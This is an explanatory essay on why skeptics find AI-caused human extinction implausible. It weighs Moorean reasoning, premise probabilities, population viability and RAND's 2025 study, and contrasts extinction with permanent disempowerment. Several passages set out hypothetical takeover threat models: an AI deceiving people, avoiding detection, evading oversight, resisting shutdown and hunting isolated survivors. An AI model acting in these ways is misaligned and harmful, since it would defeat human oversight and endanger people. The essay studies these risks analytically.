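# Human extinction, permanent disempowerment and what skeptics of AI risk find implausible

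## What does it mean to reject an argument because its conclusion is absurd?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other irreparable damage to humanity's future. People who take this possibility seriously usually argue for it in steps. They argue that companies will build systems more capable than people, that some of those systems will have goals nobody intended, that systems with such goals will try to gain power, and that people will fail to stop them. Many critics dispute one of these steps, while others reject the conclusion without disputing any particular step.

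Someone who makes the implausibility objection rejects an argument because its conclusion seems too absurd to be true, without first finding the faulty premise. For example, a dinner guest hears that AI could kill everyone, finds this ridiculous and stops listening, though she may not have heard the whole argument. If another guest had given the same reasons but concluded that people could permanently lose control of their future, she might have found that ridiculous too, since both claims sound like science fiction. But if only the first claim seems absurd to her, her objection applies only to extinction, and she has not yet answered the argument that people could lose control.

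### The Moorean shift

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. If a valid argument's conclusion is false, at least one of its premises must be false. So anyone who is sure enough that the conclusion is false can infer that some premise is false. This inference is called the Moorean shift, after the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who used it against skeptics who deny that anyone can know of physical things outside the mind. In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1962) answered them by holding up one hand, then the other, and concluding that at least two external things exist. He insisted that this was a perfectly rigorous proof.

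Moore's other example, a pencil, makes the structure easier to see. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had laid down principles about what a person can know, and by those principles Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Martin (1996), in *On Behalf of the Fool*, reconstructs the two opposed arguments. The skeptic reasons:

1. If Hume's principles are true, Moore does not know that this pencil exists.
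2. Hume's principles are true.
3. So Moore does not know that this pencil exists.

Moore reasons:

1. If Hume's principles are true, Moore does not know that this pencil exists.
2. Moore does know that this pencil exists.
3. So Hume's principles are not true.

Both arguments are valid, and Moore called them "equally good" in that respect. They share a first premise, so the dispute is only about which second premise deserves more confidence. The dinner guest's argument has the same form as Moore's: if all the steps are right, AI will kill everyone; AI will not kill everyone; so one of the steps is wrong.

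Someone who rejects an argument because its conclusion is absurd need not say which premise is false. Lycan argues in *Moore Against the New Skeptics* that a deductive proof only ever gives us a set of statements whose plausibility we can compare. The premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, so we should reject whichever is least plausible. His example is the doctrine that time is unreal, which implies that Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. Moore remembers having breakfast first, while his opponent relies on an abstract premise about the nature of past and future that has no comparable support. Lycan thinks it would be instructive to work out which premise is false, but Moore can be sure that one of them is without doing so, or even knowing what the premises are.

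That last point would excuse the dinner guest for not listening, but it holds only for a very special kind of belief. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when someone may reject an argument that looks flawless, and when doing so is simply dogmatism. Kelly takes up the philosopher David Lewis's notion of a Moorean fact, something we know better than we know any premise of a philosophical argument to the contrary. If "AI will not kill everyone" were a Moorean fact, the guest could ignore the argument. It does not look like one, because it is a forecast, and the first mark of a common-sense proposition on Lycan's list is that it concerns something someone has noted at a particular place and time, as Moore noted his pencil.

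A skeptic who rejects an argument because its conclusion is absurd has to compare her confidence that the conclusion is false with her confidence that all the premises are true. The rejection is reasonable if she is more confident that the conclusion is false and has grounds for that confidence. G. E. Moore made this comparison in *Four Forms of Scepticism*. He counted four assumptions behind Bertrand Russell's view that nobody knows for certain that a thing is a pencil. He agreed with Russell about three of them, but he was surer that he knew the pencil was there than he was of any one of the assumptions, "let alone all four". He meant what it is rational to be sure of, not how strongly one feels, and he admitted that he had no method for settling what that is.

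An argument may challenge the very grounds on which someone finds its conclusion absurd. Barry Stroud, a critic of Moore whom Lycan answers at length, tells of a murder in an English country house. An apprentice detective gets a list of everyone present from the victim's secretary, rules out all but the butler, and announces that he knows who did it. The master detective points out that the list may be incomplete. It would be ludicrous for the apprentice to reply that the master must be wrong because he, the apprentice, knows the butler did it. Stroud thinks Moore is in the apprentice's position. Lycan answers that the apprentice made a blunder anyone can recognize, trusting a list from a man who was himself a suspect, while Moore made no such blunder in believing that he has hands. Stroud can be right about the apprentice even if Lycan is right about Moore. A skeptic of AI risk who is sure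 that people will stay in charge because they always have been is close to the apprentice, since the argument she is dismissing is that machines more capable than people would change that. A skeptic who has thought about how hard it would be to kill eight billion scattered people is in a better position, though that difficulty counts much less against loss of control than against extinction.

Philosophers also disagree about how much protection common sense deserves. Lycan accepts that evidence can overturn it, as when explorers and astronomers corrected the once obvious belief that the earth was flat and motionless. He denies that a purely philosophical premise could ever do the same. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, replies that the scientific corrections depend on philosophical premises too. According to special relativity, two events can be simultaneous in one frame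 of reference and not in another, and no frame is the correct one. This conflicts with the common-sense belief that the events either happened at the same time or did not. On a rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, one frame is correct and the common-sense belief is true, but no possible experiment could distinguish the two theories. Physicists choose relativity because it is simpler. But "prefer the simpler theory" is a philosophical principle, so anyone who accepts relativity for this reason has let such a principle overturn common sense. Rinard concludes that nobody may dismiss skeptical arguments before weighing their premises one by one, but not that those arguments succeed. The case for AI risk combines philosophical claims about goals and power with claims about technology for which evidence exists, so both Lycan's view and Rinard's require examining its premises.

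### How a chain of premises weakens

There is arithmetic behind Moore's "let alone all four". Suppose an argument has five premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, and suppose that they are independent, so that learning the truth of one would not change the odds of another. The probability that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

A person can think each of an argument's five premises is 90% likely, given the ones before it, and still give all five together only a 59% chance of being true. At 80% per premise the figure is 33%, and at 70% it is 17%.

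The 59% figure assumes that the five premises, each 90% likely, are independent. If they are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true rises to 90%; if no two are ever false together, it drops to 50%. Estimating how likely each premise is given that the earlier ones are true avoids this assumption, because those probabilities can always be multiplied. The conclusion could also come true in a way the argument never mentions, so 59% is a minimum for its probability, and the probability that it is false is at most 41%.

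Suppose the dinner guest hears the whole argument, finds each of its five steps 90% likely, takes them to be independent, and still puts the conclusion at 1%. Her numbers are inconsistent, because the conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises taken jointly. She can raise the 1% to 59% or more, or she can make the Moorean shift and lower her confidence in the premises. For the joint probability of the premises to be 1% or less, at least one step must have a probability of about 40% or lower, given the steps before it (0.4⁵ is about 0.01). She does not have to know which step that is, but if she goes through all five and cannot honestly put any of them that low, she should reconsider the 1%.

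She commits herself to less if she rejects the conclusion less firmly. If she gives it a probability of 10%, it is enough for her to put one step as low as about 63%. How sure she can reasonably be that the conclusion is false depends on what the conclusion is.

### Which outcome?

Extinction means that no human being is left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the word strictly, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Permanent loss of control means that AI systems permanently replace people in determining what happens, whether or not people survive. If people do survive, their condition is called permanent disempowerment. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, they might be numerous and well off, yet have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and no realistic way of regaining it. Heavy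 reliance on machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still change the arrangement.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Who determines what happens afterwards? | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with loss of control | No | AI systems | No |
| Extinction without loss of control (for example, people use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone) | No | No one | No |
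| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | AI systems | No |
| Unrecoverable collapse: civilization falls and never recovers | Yes | People, with few means left | No |
| Recoverable catastrophe | Yes, perhaps far fewer | People, at least eventually | Yes |

Real cases may be harder to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki let their outcomes overlap, since civilization could collapse permanently and also leave the survivors disempowered. They also hold that permanence needs separate evidence, because a society that has not recovered after two centuries may still recover in the third.

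People could permanently lose control in more than one way. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against human wishes. In gradual disempowerment, people lose control step by step, even if nobody seizes it, as institutions stop depending on human work and consent.

Researchers use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in this sense in a 2002 paper. The definition most people now quote comes from his later paper *Existential Risk*, which describes a risk that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this alongside a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby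 Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Neither definition requires that everyone die. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential risks* explains the idea by starting with a single person, for whom a "terminal" outcome may be death, permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison. For a whole people, it may be genocide or permanent enslavement. Permanent disempowerment corresponds to the life sentence. Whether a particular form of it would be drastic enough to count depends partly on values.

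Extinction alone would also make a poor definition because, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so the catastrophe must be that it happens early. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's remark that "humanity" in his definitions should not exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end with it, and they accept that anyone who expected worthy successors would have to revise the classification.

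Under that assumption, every case of extinction is an existential catastrophe. A narrower outcome cannot be more probable than a wider one that contains it, so someone who gives existential catastrophe from AI a 5% chance this century cannot give extinction from AI a 6% chance over the same period. Martin gives the example of a school team, which is more likely to win some game during the season than to win any particular game. The rule also applies to extinction with loss of control, which cannot be more probable than permanent loss of control because it is one form of it. The rule does not cover the second row of the table, where everyone dies and no AI system ever takes control. Nor does it rank extinction against permanent disempowerment, because neither contains the other. The dinner guest is therefore consistent if she finds it far less likely that AI systems take control and everyone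 dies than that they take control at all. She would be inconsistent only if she thought the first outcome was more likely than the second.

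## Why would it be so hard to kill every human being?

More than eight billion people live on Earth, in almost every part of it. A catastrophe that killed 99% of them would still leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Some people who warn about AI mean that those 80 million would die too. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the outcome he expects as "literally everyone on the planet dying".

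Skeptics who doubt that humans could go extinct can point, as some forecasters do, to the difficulty of killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the research on what could do so in *Extinction of the human species*. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually all people in every environment they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls this "a very high bar", even for several disasters in combination.

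Killing everyone would be hard partly because people live in such different ways. If power and food supply chains broke down, cities would quickly become uninhabitable, but a family that hunts or herds for its food depends much less on either. If harvests failed for several years, people on a coast with good fishing might do better than people on the best farmland.

No disaster in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. According to estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh, the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Even the diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas, which killed about 90% of the people already living there, left survivors. One team of climate modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Another team expects much less soot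 and a milder outcome. Even by the first team's estimate, perhaps three billion people would survive.

### How many survivors would be enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals that a population needs to persist. The number depends on how long the population has to last and how sure we want to be that it will, so two estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other.

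Small populations inbreed and lose genetic diversity. The best-known rule of thumb, proposed by the biologist Franklin, is that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Effective size is roughly the number of individuals who pass on their genes, and it is usually much smaller than the headcount. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, which reviews estimates for many kinds of animal, gives an average ratio of about one to ten, so an effective size of 500 corresponds to about 5,000 individuals. According to *Inevitable fates?*, biologists have since raised the thresholds to 100 and 1,000, and the higher one implies about 10,000 individuals at the same ratio. The fish paper also cites a study of 102 vertebrate populations that estimated a median minimum viable population of 5,816 adults.

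Some estimates for human beings are far lower. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulated Mars settlement that needed only 22 people at the start to remain viable for 28 years. But a colony of ten counted as viable in the simulation, and 28 years is about one generation. A group that can survive that long may still be much too small to rebuild the human population.

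The Neanderthals, a human species that did die out, are a closer comparison. *Living on the edge* counts a simulated Neanderthal population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, which it assumes is a "point of no return". *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* starts with populations of 50 to 5,000 and assumes that inbreeding harmed Neanderthals about as much as it harms modern humans. In nearly all the scenarios, inbreeding alone endangered only the population of 50. The paper's larger claim is that inbreeding might be enough to explain the extinction when combined with bad luck and Allee effects (the disadvantages of living in a sparse population, such as difficulty finding a mate).

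A population that drops below one of these thresholds may still recover. In 1978 only a handful of Bawangling gibbons were left, and *Assessing the information‐content of messy data to reconstruct population recovery dynamics* models how they could have fared from various starting points. In its main scenarios, they had at least a 96.7% chance of surviving the next 45 years. Rapid growth was much less certain. With seven founders, the chance of reaching 21 animals by 1987 was between 34% and 62%. In the 1970s three bird species on Mauritius each had fewer than 50 members. All three still exist, though conservationists have helped them a great deal. Human survivors would have no such outside help, but they would be able to plan.

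Small populations are still in danger. A bad winter or a run of childless couples can shrink a tiny population, which makes the next piece of bad luck more serious. Inbreeding adds to the damage, and biologists call the resulting spiral an extinction vortex. A small population may also need more births per woman to survive. Demographers usually say that a population replaces itself if women have 2.1 children on average. In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is enough for a small population, because the figure ignores random variation between families.

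A reasonable working estimate is that five thousand people could restart the species if they lived close enough together to form families. That is about one in every 1.6 million people alive today.

### Why isolation matters more than lethality

To push humanity below 5,000 people, a hazard has to kill nearly everyone it reaches and also reach nearly everyone. Suppose it kills a share *L* of the people it reaches and misses a share *u* of a population *N* altogether. Then

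survivors = *N* × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *L*)].

Suppose a hazard kills 99.99% of the people it reaches, in a world of 8 billion. If it reaches everyone, 800,000 people survive. If it misses 1% of the population, about 81 million survive: the 80 million it missed and about 800,000 of those it reached. Raising its lethality to 100% would only reduce that total to 80 million, because it would still miss the same people.

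| Share killed among those reached | Hazard reaches everyone | Hazard misses 0.01% | Hazard misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 81 million | 159 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 81 million |
| 100% | 0 | 800,000 | 80 million |

The table understates the value of isolation because it treats all survivors alike. If one person in 10,000 survives a plague, a city of a million has about 100 survivors and most villages have none. The city's survivors have lost their families and everyone who kept the water running, and they may have trouble finding one another. An island the plague never reached still has its families, farms and boats. I expect 800,000 people in intact communities would do far better than 800,000 scattered across the world.

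People who escape a hazard at first may not stay safe. A disease can arrive months later on a fishing boat, so isolation protects a community only if it lasts until the disease has died out elsewhere. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green observe that isolated island communities have survived for thousands of years, and they think islands could protect people from many lesser dangers, including biological ones. They also list weaknesses, such as tsunamis and diseases that birds carry.

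Some islands are also countries with hospitals, universities and industry, which would matter for rebuilding. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* ranks island nations as refuges from a catastrophic pandemic, using 14 indicators and a scale from 0 to 1. Australia scores highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. These scores are comparative, not probabilities of survival, but islands did relatively well during the COVID-19 pandemic.

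Distance offers less protection against a hazard that changes the whole planet, such as smoke that blocks the sun, but some places would still suffer less than others. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, argue that some island nations in the Southern Hemisphere might survive and help to restart civilization elsewhere. Governments could also build permanently staffed shelters. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, finds that such shelters would be poor value for money per life saved, though they might be good value to anyone who also counts the future generations they would make possible.

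### Would the survivors die out after a collapse?

Eighty million survivors of a catastrophe would be far from extinct at first, but they might starve or fight one another in the following years. Rodriguez, who studied this possibility for the Forethought Foundation, asked whether a collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to extinction. She left aside how likely such a collapse is and whether technology might stagnate forever afterwards, and she called her work a first step. A collapse that people survived but never recovered from would not count as extinction.

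Dispersal also makes it harder to kill everyone. Suppose that 100 separate groups survive and that each has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Multiplying probabilities also weakened the chain of five premises, and here it favors the skeptic because extinction requires every group to die out. As before, though, the result depends on the estimates and on the assumption of independence. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all do rises to 37%. And if a single cause, such as a ruined climate, threatens them all, a hundred groups may be little safer than one.

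### RAND's attempt to find a counterexample

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a report called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would prove this wrong.

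They examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate, and asked only whether an attempt to kill everyone could succeed. They did not ask whether an AI system would ever make such an attempt, so their results don't give a probability of extinction. They also doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction are much use to policymakers.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. One reason is that governments guard these weapons closely, though the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the team limited this point to the present because it could change if governments bring AI into nuclear decisions. The other reason is that the arsenals are too small. Vermeer argues that even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads exploded, they would not contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce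 less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Edward Geist, also of RAND, told the news site The Debrief that today's weapons could probably not cause extinction but that a country could plausibly build an arsenal that would.

Not everyone is so confident about nuclear war. In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as two threats that could lead to human extinction within 75 years, at a low probability, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. But the commission ranked threats by the years of healthy life that would be lost. On that measure a war that kills 99.99% of people is almost as bad as a war that kills everyone, so the ranking doesn't show whether the last survivors would die, which was the concern of RAND's team.

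Pathogens worried the RAND team more. In his article, Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report's claim is weaker. In the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario and could not rule it out. Vermeer does the same calculation for a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people, and thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He sees isolation as the main obstacle, because communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and an AI system trying to cause extinction would have to take further action against each of them.

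The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people would move to places that remained habitable, including the poles. But industry can also make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable, so the usual argument that people are too dispersed to all be killed would fail. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, although it was unsure what part AI would play.

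In all three cases, the team judged, an AI system would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any one of these four were missing. The four are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. For example, a system that can run power stations and factories without people presumably already controls many physical systems. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI system with all four, perhaps without intending to.

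Today's systems are not capable enough even to cause loss of control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Axios article adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these abilities overlap with RAND's list. The fourth requirement, however, is a much greater obstacle to extinction than to loss of control, because an AI system could in principle control people while still relying on their labor, but it could not outlast them without some way to maintain itself.

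Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could. Skeptics who find extinction implausible can cite RAND for the view that it would be extremely difficult, but not to dismiss the idea as too ridiculous to examine, because three people who started out skeptical examined it and could not show that it was impossible.

The study also has gaps. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the team did not explain why a highly advanced AI system would limit itself to three kinds of threat. This is a fair objection to any claim that the study covers every possibility, though the reply does not work out a fourth threat in comparable detail.

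The RAND team also considered extinction by these means implausible unless someone deliberately tries to cause it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how an AI system with its own goals could instead alter the environment on a vast scale, and people would die because it is indifferent to them. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, usually by taking over their habitat. RAND's requirement of intent applies better to an attack than to this scenario.

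### What the survival record can tell us

The genus *Homo* has survived ice ages, eruptions and epidemics for a very long time. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on that record, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. A skeptic might use this as a base rate, the starting probability before considering the details of a new threat.

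One difficulty with arguing from humanity's record of survival is that only a surviving species can look back at its record. Imagine a thousand planets, each with a species like ours. Within a million years, natural disasters wipe out nearly all of these species on half the planets and almost none on the other half. Any historian alive after that will find that her own species has always survived, whichever kind of planet she lives on. Philosophers disagree about whether she may treat her own existence as evidence that her planet is one of the safe ones.

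Some evidence about natural hazards avoids this problem. Astronomers have plotted the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century. That estimate is based on telescope observations, so it would be just as reliable if our ancestors had been lucky. The low figure for natural extinction is therefore probably about right, even though the survival record alone could not establish it.

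This estimate is much less useful as a base rate for AI. The researcher Seth Baum cautions that it does not account for how old hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization, and it was never meant to cover technologies our ancestors did not face. Also, none of the hazards humanity has survived deliberately pursued every survivor. An AI system trying to kill everyone might, unlike a virus, notice that an island had closed its harbor and look for another way in.

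Isolation protects survivors only as long as nothing comes looking for them. Suppose a first disaster misses 80 million people, and something then finds and kills 10% of those remaining every year. If we ignore births, the number falls below 5,000 after about 92 years. To keep searching that long, an AI system would need machines that work and repair themselves without human help, which is RAND's fourth requirement. People would also have to be unable to stop it for most of a century, though the Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI system that had already taken control would not need to hurry.

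## What do skeptics say they find absurd?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed, and put the chance of this within ten years above 10%. Several commentators replied that the idea of AI killing everyone was a fantasy.

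We can test whether a skeptic's objection applies only to extinction by asking whether it still counts if people survive but AI systems permanently decide what happens. That machines will never seek power would be a reason to doubt either outcome, but that eight billion people are too scattered to kill would only be a reason to doubt extinction.

### Doubting that everyone would die

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, has explained his doubts about extinction several times. His 2023 essay *p(doom)* is named after Silicon Valley slang for the probability that AI kills everyone. In it, he found it hard to construct a realistic scenario of "literal, full-on extinction", because people are resourceful and live all over the globe. COVID-19 killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubted that even a nuclear war would kill everyone.

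He thought a catastrophe much more likely, and defined it as an incident that kills perhaps 1% of the population or more, at least 80 million people. In one of his examples, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and the two countries go to war. He also warned against relying on his failure to imagine extinction, since some people once could not imagine aircraft or nuclear weapons.

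Marcus has kept roughly this position, though his tone has changed. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Jammot (2023) quotes him as not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book. In 2023 he complained that people were ridiculing those who worried about doom, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026) he himself wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He now argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the AI companies richer and more powerful by attracting investors.

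Marcus still doubts extinction mainly for the reason he gave in 2023. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he writes, someone would have to explain how they would annihilate the whole species, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He still expects lesser harms, and in October he warned that AI will cost human lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

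Marcus's argument that people are too widely spread to kill does not apply to permanent disempowerment. He still has a reason to doubt that people will lose control soon, because he does not believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". But he has not claimed that people could never lose control. He presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, and in *p(doom)* he wrote that nobody has a clue whether superintelligent machines would dominate people.

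Gary Marcus calls Coxon's firsthand description of how people at the two companies think "plausible," but he says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do anytime soon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes both remarks but takes "plausible" as a concession that the danger is not something to laugh off.

### Doubting that AI could take control

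Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out his reasons for optimism in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks his argument into 15 premises. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can first build a system as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they go. He compares this to the turbojet, which became safer as engineers refined it over decades. He thinks that social animals have an inborn desire to dominate, and that people have no significant incentive to build this desire into a machine. He also thinks people could use good AI systems against any that went rogue.

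Nearly all of these premises are reasons to think people will stay in control, so they count against permanent disempowerment as much as against extinction. The exceptions concern biological and chemical weapons, and are mainly reasons to doubt mass killing. LeCun says a chatbot adds little to what a search engine or a library already offers, and cannot provide the practical expertise needed to build such a weapon.

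LeCun says which steps of the argument he thinks are false, so he is not making the implausibility objection, and other people can check those steps. Marcus did so in *p(doom)*, calling LeCun's reasoning circular. Marcus wrote that everyone wants machines that don't dominate people, but the question is whether anyone can build them, which LeCun had assumed.

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by bad ones, and whether people will find countermeasures in time, as they have with earlier technologies. On the last two points, Yampolskiy answers that people would get no second chance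 after an existential catastrophe. They would get none after permanent disempowerment either, so the two men could have the same argument about it.

Some journalists also argue that people still control AI. A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), says that the AI agents involved in recent hacking sprees remain under the control of their handlers, who encouraged the hacking and then stopped paying attention. If this is right, AI has not taken control from anyone. But the claim is about the systems of 2026, and inattentive handlers may not keep control of more capable ones. The column also quotes RAND's Michael Vermeer calling forecasts of AI-driven extinction "prophecies".

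TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind and so cannot decide anything. If so, it cannot decide to seize power either, which rules out most versions of an AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is harder to rule out this way, because institutions could hand tasks to software one by one until people no longer had any real say, without any system deciding to take over.

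A skeptic may also doubt that AI would defeat humanity but not find the idea absurd. Lawfare's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the book's thesis unproven. The reviewer asks how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. These questions don't depend on whether AI could hunt down the last survivors, so they remain if we restate the risk as permanent disempowerment.

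### Science fiction, distraction and failed prophecies

Other critics object to the attention that such scenarios receive. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, compared the story of a murderous superintelligence to a familiar Hollywood plot. The researchers accepted that AI could accidentally contribute to millions of deaths and that extinction was not impossible. But they thought extinction extremely unlikely, and they worried that discussing it would draw attention away from present harms such as surveillance and disinformation.

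Richards and colleagues argue that AI as it stood when they wrote could not drive us extinct in any of the ways one species can do this to another: competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment. People supply AI with energy, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would presumably try to keep us alive, just as we need plants for their oxygen. AI would stop depending on us only if machines could run the whole economy, from mining to chip-making. Getting there would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

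The comparison with plants is much less reassuring if the question is who has control. We keep plants alive because we need them, and we also decide where they grow. An AI system that needed human labor would have a reason to keep people alive, but it might also have a reason to keep them working. The argument that people can intervene at each step still applies, because people who can stop the automation can prevent both extinction and disempowerment.

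Richards and colleagues also compare worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. They say an unlikely disaster should not take priority just because it would be so terrible. This objection is weaker if permanent disempowerment is considerably more likely than extinction. Their complaint about distraction is also weaker, at least for gradual disempowerment, because they already list automation, manipulation and the concentration of power as present concerns, and people could start to lose control in these ways.

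The investor Marc Andreessen comes closest to making the implausibility objection. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his interview with Fridman, he says that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. His argument also relies on the premise that "AI will destroy humanity" is an extraordinary claim, which the study lists as implicit. He should accept weaker proof for loss of control only if he finds it less extraordinary than extinction, and the reconstruction does not settle whether he does. His complaint about testability could apply to either outcome.

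Philip Ball's position on this point is also unclear. The introduction to his *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026) describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry, but "destroy" could mean killing everyone or something less. Ball's suspicion of the industry would apply to either claim if AI companies were making it, but their motive for making a claim does not show that it is false.

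Skeptics also often doubt AI risk because earlier predictions of doom were wrong. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, published in The American Conservative, the writer recalls practicing for nuclear war under a school desk, then hearing that nuclear winter and later climate change would kill everyone, and is therefore "a little skeptical" about AI. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, adds the feared population crisis, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He also points out that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

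Failed predictions of extinction have the same weakness as humanity's survival record, because only survivors can look back on either. Past predictions that machines would take control are a fairer test, since people might have survived to see them come true. A skeptic who argues from failed predictions may therefore have a better case against permanent disempowerment than against extinction, provided that people did make such predictions about machines and enough time has passed to judge them. The American Conservative's writer is becoming less skeptical. After asking an AI system how AI could cause extinction, the writer found some of its ideas "scarily plausible", and says humans may well lose control of their destiny once they are no longer the most intelligent thing on the planet.

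Critics' summaries of skeptics' views can be too vague to classify. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics writer Noah Smith as finding it inconceivable that a hostile AI could end the human race. The post attributes such objections to the belief that computers have no arms or legs and that people can simply turn them off. A commenter replies that Aaronson was asking only how two forthcoming models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, could kill everyone. If so, he could still worry about later models. The post's description does not show whether any of the three would find permanent disempowerment easier to believe.

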